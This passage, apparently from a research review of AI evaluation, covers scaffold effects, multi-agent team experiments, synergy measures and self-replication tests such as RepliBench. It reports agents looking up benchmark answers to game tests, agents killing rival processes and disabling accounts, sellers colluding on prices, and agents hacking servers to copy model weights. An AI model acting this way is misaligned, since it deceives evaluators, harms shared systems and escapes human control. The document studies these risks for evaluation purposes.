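OpenCode reportedly used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but that ratio is probably too high. With Qwen, Goose's reported total works out at about 750 tokens per turn, which seems low because an agent normally resends its instructions and the conversation so far to the model on every turn. Goose's count may omit much of this repeated text, and Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a likely contributor to the gap.

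Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models on real software repairs in the scaffolds Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the last of which gives the model only a command line. They also reran the same model in the same scaffold to measure how much scores vary by chance, a control that most scaffold comparisons lack.

On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun switched a median of 13% of tasks between success and failure. Changing the scaffold also switched 13%, and changing the model switched 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. The largest difference that Vats and Golev found, 8 points on 50 tasks, is therefore hard to interpret without a rerun.

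Some pairings of model and scaffold did show a real effect. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. In 34 of its runs, the model's response hit a length limit and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. All but one of those runs failed. Claude Code did prompt the model to continue, and only one of its runs failed this way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, so neither of those two scaffolds is better in general.

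Costs also depended on which scaffold was paired with which model. The most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10% more with another. mini-SWE-agent sent the shortest instructions but sometimes used the most tokens, because the model took more steps and the history grew with each one.

### Testing components in combination

Swapping a whole scaffold does not show which of its components matter. Removing them one at a time can mislead when one component can do another's job, as with the checker and the self-testing code writer in the invented pipeline. Claude Code may be a real example. Liu and Han removed its file-editing tools in one test and its command line in another, and each time the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. The model can change files with either, so removing both would probably leave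 it unable to repair anything.

A factorial design tests every combination of scaffold components. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, May 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components, each present or absent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on each step. All five were instructions added to the prompt, and the tool-use instructions also gave the model its search commands.

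The main experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, on 100 questions that require facts from several documents. The F1 score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, from 0 to 1. Tool use alone scored 0.284, the best of the 32 versions, while all five components together scored 0.210. Liu calls such losses "cross-component interference".

The following two-by-two table covers four of the versions. All four include tool use, and none includes planning or memory.

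| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Without structured reasoning | 0.284 | 0.212 |
| With structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.271 |

Suppose an engineer starts with a system that has both reflection and structured reasoning, which scores 0.271, and removes one component at a time. The score falls to 0.217 without reflection and to 0.212 without structured reasoning. Each component seems to contribute more than 0.05, so the engineer keeps both and never tests the system without either, which scores 0.284.

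Building up from tool use alone misleads in the other direction. Structured reasoning lowers the score by 0.067 and reflection lowers it by 0.072, so an engineer who assumed that the losses add up would predict 0.145 for the two together. The actual score is 0.271. The difference, 0.126, is the interaction:

0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = 0.126

The table is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of the effect. When Liu repeated these versions with ten random seeds, the average scores were 0.233 for neither component, 0.215 for structured reasoning, 0.193 for reflection and 0.220 for both. The interaction shrank to 0.045, roughly as much as single scores varied between repeats. A regression without interactions also predicted the 32 scores better than one that included every pairwise interaction. But tool use has by far the largest effect on those scores, with an average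 of 0.204 for versions that have it and 0.043 for the rest, so a regression can fit well and still miss smaller interactions. Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design, because the tool-use instructions also explained how to submit an answer.

There is stronger evidence that using all five components lowers the overall score. Over the ten repeats, tool use alone averaged 0.233, while all five components averaged 0.177. But the best combination changed with the task. On school mathematics problems, tool use with structured reasoning and reflection solved 43%, all five components solved 24%, and tool use alone solved 22%. The effects also varied by model. With a larger Llama model, adding reflection to tool use helped on the document questions instead of hurting. With Claude Haiku 4.5, most combinations that Liu tried scored almost the same. An evaluator who ablates a system with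 one model therefore cannot assume that a component will matter equally after the model is upgraded.

The number of versions doubles with each added component, so ten components would need 1,024. A tester with a limited budget could instead choose pairs of components that seem likely to interact, such as two that can do the same job, and run all four versions of each pair.

### System scores under a model's name

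Public rankings rarely include enough information to separate the model from the scaffold. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, argues that many reported model scores are really scores for a model plus its scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 57.2%. According to the ICML 2026 paper *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, both use the same model, but Pro adds tools and parallel computation, and leaderboards list both as "GPT-5.5". The paper's pilot audit of 26 entries on 11 benchmarks found that such undisclosed additions were pervasive.

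The 15.8-point difference reflects the whole system, with both tools and parallel computation added, so the two scores cannot show which addition produced it. Separating their effects would take two more tests, one with only tools and one with only parallel computation. The paper also proposes that developers report scores relative to the computation used, which would show how much of the gain repeated attempts could explain.

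The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking led by researchers at Princeton, records the scaffold and cost alongside each score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. Before this, researchers had tested four or more of the leaderboard's models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. On the other seven, differences in scaffolds could easily have explained the difference between two models' scores.

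Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to inspect the logs. They found agents that searched the internet for a benchmark's answers instead of solving the task. They also found one scaffold that leaked test data, and excluded that scaffold. They warn that scaffolds can also fail silently and make a model look weaker than it is. Liu and Han also saw agents look up answers. In their early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the published fix, so they discarded those runs and cut off the internet. Without the logs, a tester might have counted the downloads as successful repairs.

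The scaffold can matter even when it adds no tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter for the company's features (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

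ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups, using results for an earlier version of the model. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the standard setup, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for about $19,000. When told to reason little, it scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% with the adapter.

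The adapter runs cost less, so more computation cannot explain these gains. The adapter also contains no strategy for the games, so the model must have been doing the planning in both setups. The standard setup made the model lose much of its reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

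OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* credits the 99.9% score to the model. This fairly describes what the model can do under suitable conditions, but comparing the score with a competitor's from the standard setup would be misleading. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, because the standard setup compares models under the same minimal conditions and the adapter shows how well each model does with its developer's own features.

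### Why the results conflict

The results conflict largely because the researchers compared different scaffolds. Claude Code, Codex, ReAct and Triframe all let a model run commands, read the results and try again. In METR's tests, replacing one adequate scaffold with another made little difference. The effects are larger when a scaffold lacks something the task requires, such as a way to remember earlier reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 or to continue a response that has reached its length limit.

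*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a coding scaffold running the same model. The first kept the full conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a context limit of 20,480 tokens, the second version solved 72 of 169 tasks and the first solved 43. A test with short tasks and ample context might have found no difference.

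*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that Frieder built around an open model. Its agents use files as memory, storing confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public competition leaderboard. Frieder attributes this result to many complementary choices in design, computation and training rather than to any single component.

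How much a scaffold can contribute depends on the model's ability. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a study of AI for cyberattacks, the scaffold accounted for nearly all of a small model's success at finding a planted target. A stronger model may need less help, but results on GAIA and ARC-AGI-3 show that even leading models can perform much worse in an unsuitable scaffold.

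Faults in the connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can also look like differences in capability. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. They also cite an unchanged setup whose scores varied by up to 6 points over ten runs, which is more than some published differences between scaffolds.

### What one scaffold can establish

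A valid success in any scaffold shows that the model can succeed in at least that scaffold. If P(m, s) is the true success rate of model m in scaffold s, then the best rate over all scaffolds that an evaluator might use satisfies

max P(m, s) ≥ P(m, s₀)

where s₀ is the scaffold actually tested. A single scaffold therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do. The distance between the two sides is the elicitation gap. Nobody can measure it fully, because nobody can try every scaffold, but each better scaffold reveals more of it. Starace cites an earlier comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on software repairs with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

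The bound applies to the true success rate, so a lucky run or a leaked answer can still produce a score above the bound. Reporting the highest score from many scaffolds makes a lucky score more likely. METR reduces this risk by choosing the scaffold on a small set of development tasks and then testing the model on a separate set.

If a system will always run in one scaffold, its result in that scaffold matters more than its result in the best possible one. But users and developers often change scaffolds without changing the model. GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% after a change in how the system stored its reasoning. Tomašev and colleagues predicted that a better orchestrator could suddenly give a network new capabilities, and here a change to a single agent's memory had a similar effect.

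Testing a lone model with a poor scaffold also makes the gain from composition look larger than it is, as careless elicitation did in the invented pipeline. If a team of communicating agents built on GPT-6 Astra scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3, it would score 27 points higher than one agent on the standard setup but 10 points lower than one agent with the adapter.

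## Experiments that compare teams of agents with agents working alone

In a fair test of a team, the lone agent has an equally good scaffold and an equal budget. Testers can equalise budgets by dividing one agent's budget among the team's members, or by giving each member a full budget and comparing the team with the same number of agents working separately. Researchers ran both kinds of experiment in 2025 and 2026, and the difference in how they equalised budgets explains much of the apparent conflict between their results. All the agents were general language models. Some scaffolds gave them narrow roles, while others ran identical copies with identical instructions.

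### One budget divided among several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams that split the same token budget. Each attempt had about 4,800 tokens for reasoning, and the prompts and tools stayed the same throughout. The April 2026 version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement of agents.

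The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the scaffold joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the members debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its members can also message one another. The table gives average success rates for three of the five arrangements.

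| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 28% | 17% |

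On Finance-Agent, the centralised team scored 28 percentage points higher than the single agent, a relative gain of 81%. On PlanCraft, which requires sequential planning, every kind of team did worse than the single agent. The relative loss ranged from 39% for hybrid teams to 70% for independent ones.

The logs suggest why. In PlanCraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a stone wall, place six blocks and craft the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. The extra agents used up tokens without making the task shorter. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news while others read company filings or assessed operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

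Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict which arrangement would do best. Its predictions were correct for 87% of the combinations held out from the fitting, but it explained only 37% of the variation in success rates. A simpler version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added little.

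The regression also suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold depends on an interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents, which was no longer statistically significant when the researchers accounted for all 260 results coming from only six benchmarks. The threshold matched 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line benchmarks, although each case used only 20 tasks. The threshold is a reasonable rule of thumb for a fixed budget, but not an established limit on what teams can do.

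### What the factor of 17.2 measures

According to Kim and colleagues, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. Averaged over the six benchmarks in the table, independent teams failed 62% of the time and single agents 54%, a ratio of about 1.1, so the 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents.

The larger figure is an estimate, based on the tokens in the logs, of how much extra work errors cause as they spread. This amplification had no significant effect on success once the regression included the other measures of coordination. An evaluator can take the figure as a sign that unchecked errors waste effort, but can't use it to calculate how much they raise the risk of failure.

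Independent teams in this study are also a much weaker baseline than the best of k independent attempts. The scaffold put the agents' outputs together without selecting the best answer or taking a vote, so a correct answer from one agent could appear alongside wrong ones from the others.

### Teams that share what they find

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compares team@k, the success rate of a team of k communicating agents, with best@k, the chance that at least one of k agents working separately succeeds. Every agent had a full budget. The comparison requires the separate agents to be isolated, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident were not.

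The agents in a team were identical and had no orchestrator. They shared a directory with a log of findings and a record of scores. Each agent had to declare an approach that no other agent had claimed, and was supposed to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. For each game, the researchers ran 64 solo attempts, 20 attempts by teams of three and 20 by teams of five. If s of n solo attempts succeed, then

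best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the record are all failures. In the game FT09, for example, 6 of 64 solo attempts succeeded, which gives a best@3 of 26%. Teams of three solved the game 90% of the time.

Across all 25 games, teams of three succeeded an average of 4.6% of the time, about the same as 13 independent agents. Teams of five succeeded 8.0% of the time, about the same as 33 independent agents. At both sizes, a team matched at least four times as many agents working separately. The next table shows where the successes came from. The column for 33 independent agents is calculated from the formula and the solo results.

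| Game | 5 independent agents | 33 independent agents | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 8% | 52% | 20% |
| SB26 | 8% | 52% | 15% |
| Each of the other 21 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 2.2% | 8.1% | 8.0% |

The team and the 33 independent agents reach the same average by solving different games. The number 33 also depends heavily on two rare results, because AR25 and SB26 were each solved in only one of 64 solo attempts. If each had been solved twice, about 21 independent agents would have matched the team, whereas if neither had been solved, the team's average would have been out of reach for any number of independent agents.

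The results on LP85 are stronger evidence that a team can do something its members cannot do alone. All 64 solo attempts failed, while 13 of 20 teams succeeded. Even if solo agents had a success rate of 4.6%, about the highest that is plausible after 64 failures, at least one of five would solve the game only 21% of the time. Giving a lone agent five times the usual number of actions did not help much either, as it cleared any given level of LP85 in at most 10% of attempts.

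This result holds for Sonnet 4.6 but not for single agents in general, since Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark. But an evaluator who tested only Sonnet 4.6 working alone would have wrongly concluded that a system built from it could not solve LP85.

Although each agent had an equal budget, teams had produced nearly twice as many tokens by the end as the same number of independent agents. But the pools of 13 and 33 independent agents needed 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens, respectively, as the teams they matched.

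### When communication helps

Suppose, in an invented example, that a task has two stages. Agent A would need one hour for the first stage and five for the second, while agent B would need four hours and then two. Working separately, each takes six hours. If A shares its result after an hour and B completes the second stage from there, they finish in three. In general, if agent i needs time X_ij for stage j, the finishing times are

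independent agents: min_i Σ_j X_ij

communicating team: Σ_j min_i X_ij

Independent agents succeed quickly only if the same agent is quick at every stage, whereas a team can rely on a different quick agent at each stage. With a single stage, the team and the independent agents take the same time, so communication brings no advantage.

The formula assumes that sharing uses no resources, that agents can recognise real progress, and that they keep searching in different directions. Communication did not help when these assumptions failed. Park and colleagues found that independent agents were ahead until each had produced about 400,000 tokens, because teams put effort into coordination before it improves their results. Five agents splitting one agent's budget did worse on LP85 and SB26 than a single agent with the whole budget. Kim and colleagues found similar losses on PlanCraft when they divided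 the budget.

Poor feedback may explain why teams of two agents did no better than two independent attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents often cannot tell whether a partial solution is right. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent solved 53% of tasks, teams of two solved 61%, and the better of two independent attempts solved 62%. The independent pair had an advantage because it could submit two solutions, while the team had to agree on one. With only 89 tasks and two runs of the teams, the difference between 61% and 62% is too small to mean much.

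One agent can make another's idea work, as happened when agents had to write a program that fits irregular pieces into as small a rectangle as possible. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most neighbours, but its own version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the proposal in the log, rebuilt the method and made it fast enough to search more positions. A third extended it to count contact with the walls. The program from this team, the best of 20, filled 94.5% of the space on average, compared with 88.3% for the best of 60 agents working alone. Because these are only the best results from each group, they don't show how reliably teams can do this well.

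*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared teams with independent agents on twelve tasks, using the model Qwen3.8-27B. The advantage of a single team grew with size up to ten members, but once a team reached the best size for its task, adding another team worked better than adding more members. Results also varied so much between runs that a single team could do worse than the best independent agent on a task where the best of several teams would do better.

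Researchers can remove communication between agents to test whether it contributes to a team's performance. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) tested teams in which a lead agent directed several workers, with and without a tool that let any of them message each other. Teams built on the two stronger models did no better with the tool, and teams built on the weakest model scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower. Most messages were reports to the lead, which already received each worker's results. Frequent messaging is therefore poor evidence that a team's success depends on communication.

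### Anthropic's search with 45 agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic told 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

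The team found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but it also searched a wider area. About half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories that Anthropic had restricted the independent agents to. When Anthropic counted only flaws in those directories, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw.

This correction removes most of the evidence that communication made the search more efficient. Communication may still have had an effect, because the team decided for itself where to look. Its members also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, although they all started with the same prompt. A better baseline would be 45 agents that could search anywhere but had no forum.

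Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. An agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was valid, so the totals may include false alarms like those AISLE's small models produced.

In other experiments, Anthropic's teams did worse than a single agent. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts given to every member favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were split among them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups built on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Testing each agent with all the facts would have shown that it could reason about the choice, but not that a group would fail to share or use what its members knew.

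Some harmful behaviour appeared only when several agents shared an environment. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and did not tell them about one another. The agents mistook one another's changes for sabotage and began to disable accounts and kill competing processes. With Mythos 5, the conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs, whereas in most runs with two older models it ended by force or did not end. Each agent had an ordinary programming task, so there would have been no conflict if one agent had been tested alone.

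### Information that only the group carries

Success rates show whether a team does better than its members, but not whether the members' actions fit together. Some researchers measure this with information theory. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. If X and Y are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) · p(y), so every logarithm is zero. If Y is a fair coin flip and X is a copy of it, the mutual information is one bit.

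Suppose two agents each output a random bit, and the target is the "exclusive or" of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only one agent's bit has even odds of guessing the target, so each bit alone has zero mutual information with the target. Someone who sees both bits knows the target exactly, so together they carry one bit of information about it. Information that parts carry jointly but not separately is called synergy. Synergy in this sense describes how actions relate to a target, whereas researchers who use the word for the gain from composition mean that a team performs better.

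Partial information decomposition separates synergy from the other kinds of information:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either agent can supply alone. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to agent 1 and agent 2, and S is synergy, the information available only from both agents together. Agent 1 alone supplies R + U₁, and agent 2 alone supplies R + U₂. In the exclusive-or example, both sums are zero, so S is one bit. If both agents copied the target, R would be one bit and S would be zero.

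Most cases are less clear, because there are four unknowns and only three equations. Suppose the target is 1 only when both bits are 1. Together the two carry 0.811 bits of information about the target, and each alone carries 0.311. A common rule sets R equal to the smaller of the two single-agent amounts, which makes the synergy 0.5 bits. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts as synergy only what someone could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either bit, and gets 0.311 bits. The system is fully known in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of definition.

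### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

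Agents that all use the same strategy will struggle. If they all choose the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so a group with a target of 123 might swing between 120 and 130 forever. To reach 123, some agents have to choose higher numbers than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents had only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the persona condition, each agent also had a character description, such as an engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might choose.

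One test asked whether the group predicted its own future better than its members did separately. With V_t as the group's error in round t, and X_k,t as the amount by which agent k's number exceeded an equal share of the target, the score is

I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_t+1)

A positive score suggests synergy, but a negative one is inconclusive because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it. Another test measured the synergy between the two agents in each pair in predicting the pair's next choices. Riedl also measured how well three agents together predicted the group's next error, and tested whether particular agents consistently chose higher or lower numbers than the rest.

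Agents that share the same habits can appear to coordinate, so Riedl added controls. He swapped numbers between agents within each round, which removes any stable roles but keeps the round's total. He also shifted the agents' records in time, which keeps each agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. As a further control, he subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that all searched by halving the range and could not coordinate.

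In the pair test, significant synergy appeared in 37% of plain groups, 44% of groups with personas and 18% of groups told to think about others. Three agents together predicted the group's next error better than chance only in the groups told to think about others, but no better than the best pair among them. This looks more like alignment on a common goal than like synergy.

In the test of the whole group, only about 3.5% of groups had individually significant results, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Riedl's evidence from this test comes from pooling the groups, whose typical score was above zero in all three conditions.

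The result of the pair test also depended on the choice of control. The main analysis sorted each agent's choices into two categories, high and low. When Riedl used three categories instead, the two ways of removing shared habits led to opposite conclusions. The table gives the p-values for synergy above zero, and a low value is evidence of synergy.

| Condition | Time trends removed | Simple programs' behaviour subtracted |
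|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Personas | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Riedl prefers the right-hand column because the simple programs imitate what agents would do without coordination. That is a good reason, but the result reverses depending on which control is used, so it needs to be repeated on another task before evaluators rely on it.

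The link to performance was also weak. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success by itself, though groups with both did better (p = 0.014). The instruction's estimated benefit to success through increased synergy was just short of significant (p = 0.053). Groups built on a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved the task only 5.5% to 14% of the time, yet their pooled results in the pair test were significant.

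### What a synergy measurement can establish

Riedl and Rosas argue that claims of emergence should rest on measurements like these. Researchers use "emergence" to describe a team outperforming its members, a person and a model succeeding together, and a network developing an ability that no single part explains. Without a shared criterion, these claims cannot be compared or refuted. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task.

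Riedl and Rosas's proposal is most useful as a standard for reporting. Researchers would have to state what counts as a part, which outcome the parts are supposed to predict, over what time interval, and what the result would look like without interaction. They would also check their software on cases with known answers, such as the exclusive-or function. Riedl and Rosas do not want to replace simpler measures, which they say are often more practical.

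The synergy criterion can miss important capabilities. MAKER's workers usually gave the same answer, so most of their information was redundant, yet voting among them produced all of MAKER's gain in reliability. An evaluator who looked only for synergy might have overlooked this gain, but comparing the team with a single worker would have revealed it.

Small samples make unrelated actions look connected. Suppose two agents each choose high or low at random, and a tester records ten transitions between rounds. There are four possible current states and four possible next states, so ten observations leave most combinations empty. The usual estimate of the mutual information between current and next states would average about 0.7 bits, although the true value is zero. With 100 transitions, the average would fall below 0.1 bits. Statistical corrections and shuffled records reduce this bias but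 do not remove it.

Short records cause another problem when a task ends as soon as a group succeeds. In Riedl's experiment, about 23% of groups finished before the tenth round. Groups that failed played longer and had more time to develop patterns, which can make synergy look like a cause of failure. Riedl therefore compared only the first ten rounds and adjusted for the groups that had already finished. This comparison misses any synergy that developed later.

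The number of possible combinations also grows so fast that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more parts. Riedl measured pairs and triplets instead, but this method can miss synergy that appears only among four or more agents. In a deployed system, the evaluator must choose what to record, such as messages, tool calls or files. Each choice may give a different result, and none is correct for every purpose.

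*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) proposes a measure that might give early warning of the sudden transition that Tomašev and colleagues described. In its mathematical model, agents earn more when they take complementary roles, and stable roles appear once the feedback between the agents' reputations and actions is strong enough. Before that point, small differences between the agents already show which roles are likely to form. The model's agents follow simple equations, so the measure still needs to be tested on language models.

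A group of agents can show synergy without being more capable than one agent. The groups in Riedl's game showed signs of synergy, but the task was hard only because ten agents had to share it. Their ten numbers can add up to anything from 0 to 500, and a lone agent allowed to name the total could find any target in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. Riedl says he did not try to show that a group outperforms one agent.

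Agents can also coordinate dangerously without synergy. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. When prices match, knowing one seller's price is enough to know the others, so the information is redundant, and a test that looked only for synergy could miss the collusion.

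## RepliBench and the inference from parts to whole

In the experiments on teams, each system attempted a whole task. For autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human control, evaluators have mostly tested individual steps, because a realistic test of the whole would be expensive, could require fraud or break-ins, and might release copies that nobody could recall. They test each step in a closed environment and infer what the system could do outside it. The systems tested are usually general language models, which are narrow only in that each test covers one step.

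### The first tests

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as four abilities: making money, using it to obtain computing power, installing the system's own weights and scaffold on new machines, and changing strategy when one fails. The researchers worked at the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. They built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, from finding a password in a set of files to a simulated phishing attack on a volunteer. A person checked actions that would affect the outside world and simulated the results of some of them.

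The agents often failed to create online accounts, so RepliBench supplied accounts for most tasks. Otherwise, one early failure would have hidden what the agents could do in later steps. Testing steps separately also gives earlier warning. If a task has four independent steps and a model succeeds at each 20% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 600 attempts. At 80% per step, it succeeds 41% of the time. A test of the whole task would show almost no progress for much of that improvement.

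The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues had chosen tasks they considered easier than full replication, so they concluded that these agents were far from capable of it. They did not extend this conclusion to the underlying models, because better scaffolds or further training could produce stronger agents. The released version of GPT-4, for example, completed three more tasks than a pre-release version.

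### Four domains and 20 families of tasks

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (April 2025) covers the steps more systematically. It works backwards from replication to the capabilities required, using a method adapted from fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how a system could fail. The capabilities fall into four domains: obtaining the model's weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining resources such as money and computing power, and persisting without coming back under human control. The domains contain 20 families of tasks, but the institute's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another. Where possible, the tasks use simulated versions of services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

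The institute tested seven models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions, that number fell to 9. The models were good at obtaining computing power from simulated providers but struggled to set up copies that would last. Every model failed an identity check that required forged documents.

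Later models did much better. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Those two models were still weaker at the later stages, and the institute considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

### Tests of the whole sequence in 2026

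Several groups have since tested the whole sequence in isolated or simplified settings. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and start a working copy of a model there. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let an agent built on a small open model run for seven days in an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws.

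In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported that in Anthropic's own tests, the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence. The tests were simplified and, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), left out some security steps. The detailed result for GLM-5.2 in the table comes from a Chinese news account, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026).

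| Test | Model that did the work | What it copied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% of runs |
| Air and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% of runs |
| Air and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% of runs |
| Guan and colleagues | A small open model | Itself | 20 of 33 machines on average |
| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2 | A model with 8 billion parameters | All 8 machines in four of five runs |

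The percentages exclude runs where the model refused, so they measure capability rather than tendency. Capability has risen quickly. On the same test, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had succeeded in 6% of runs.

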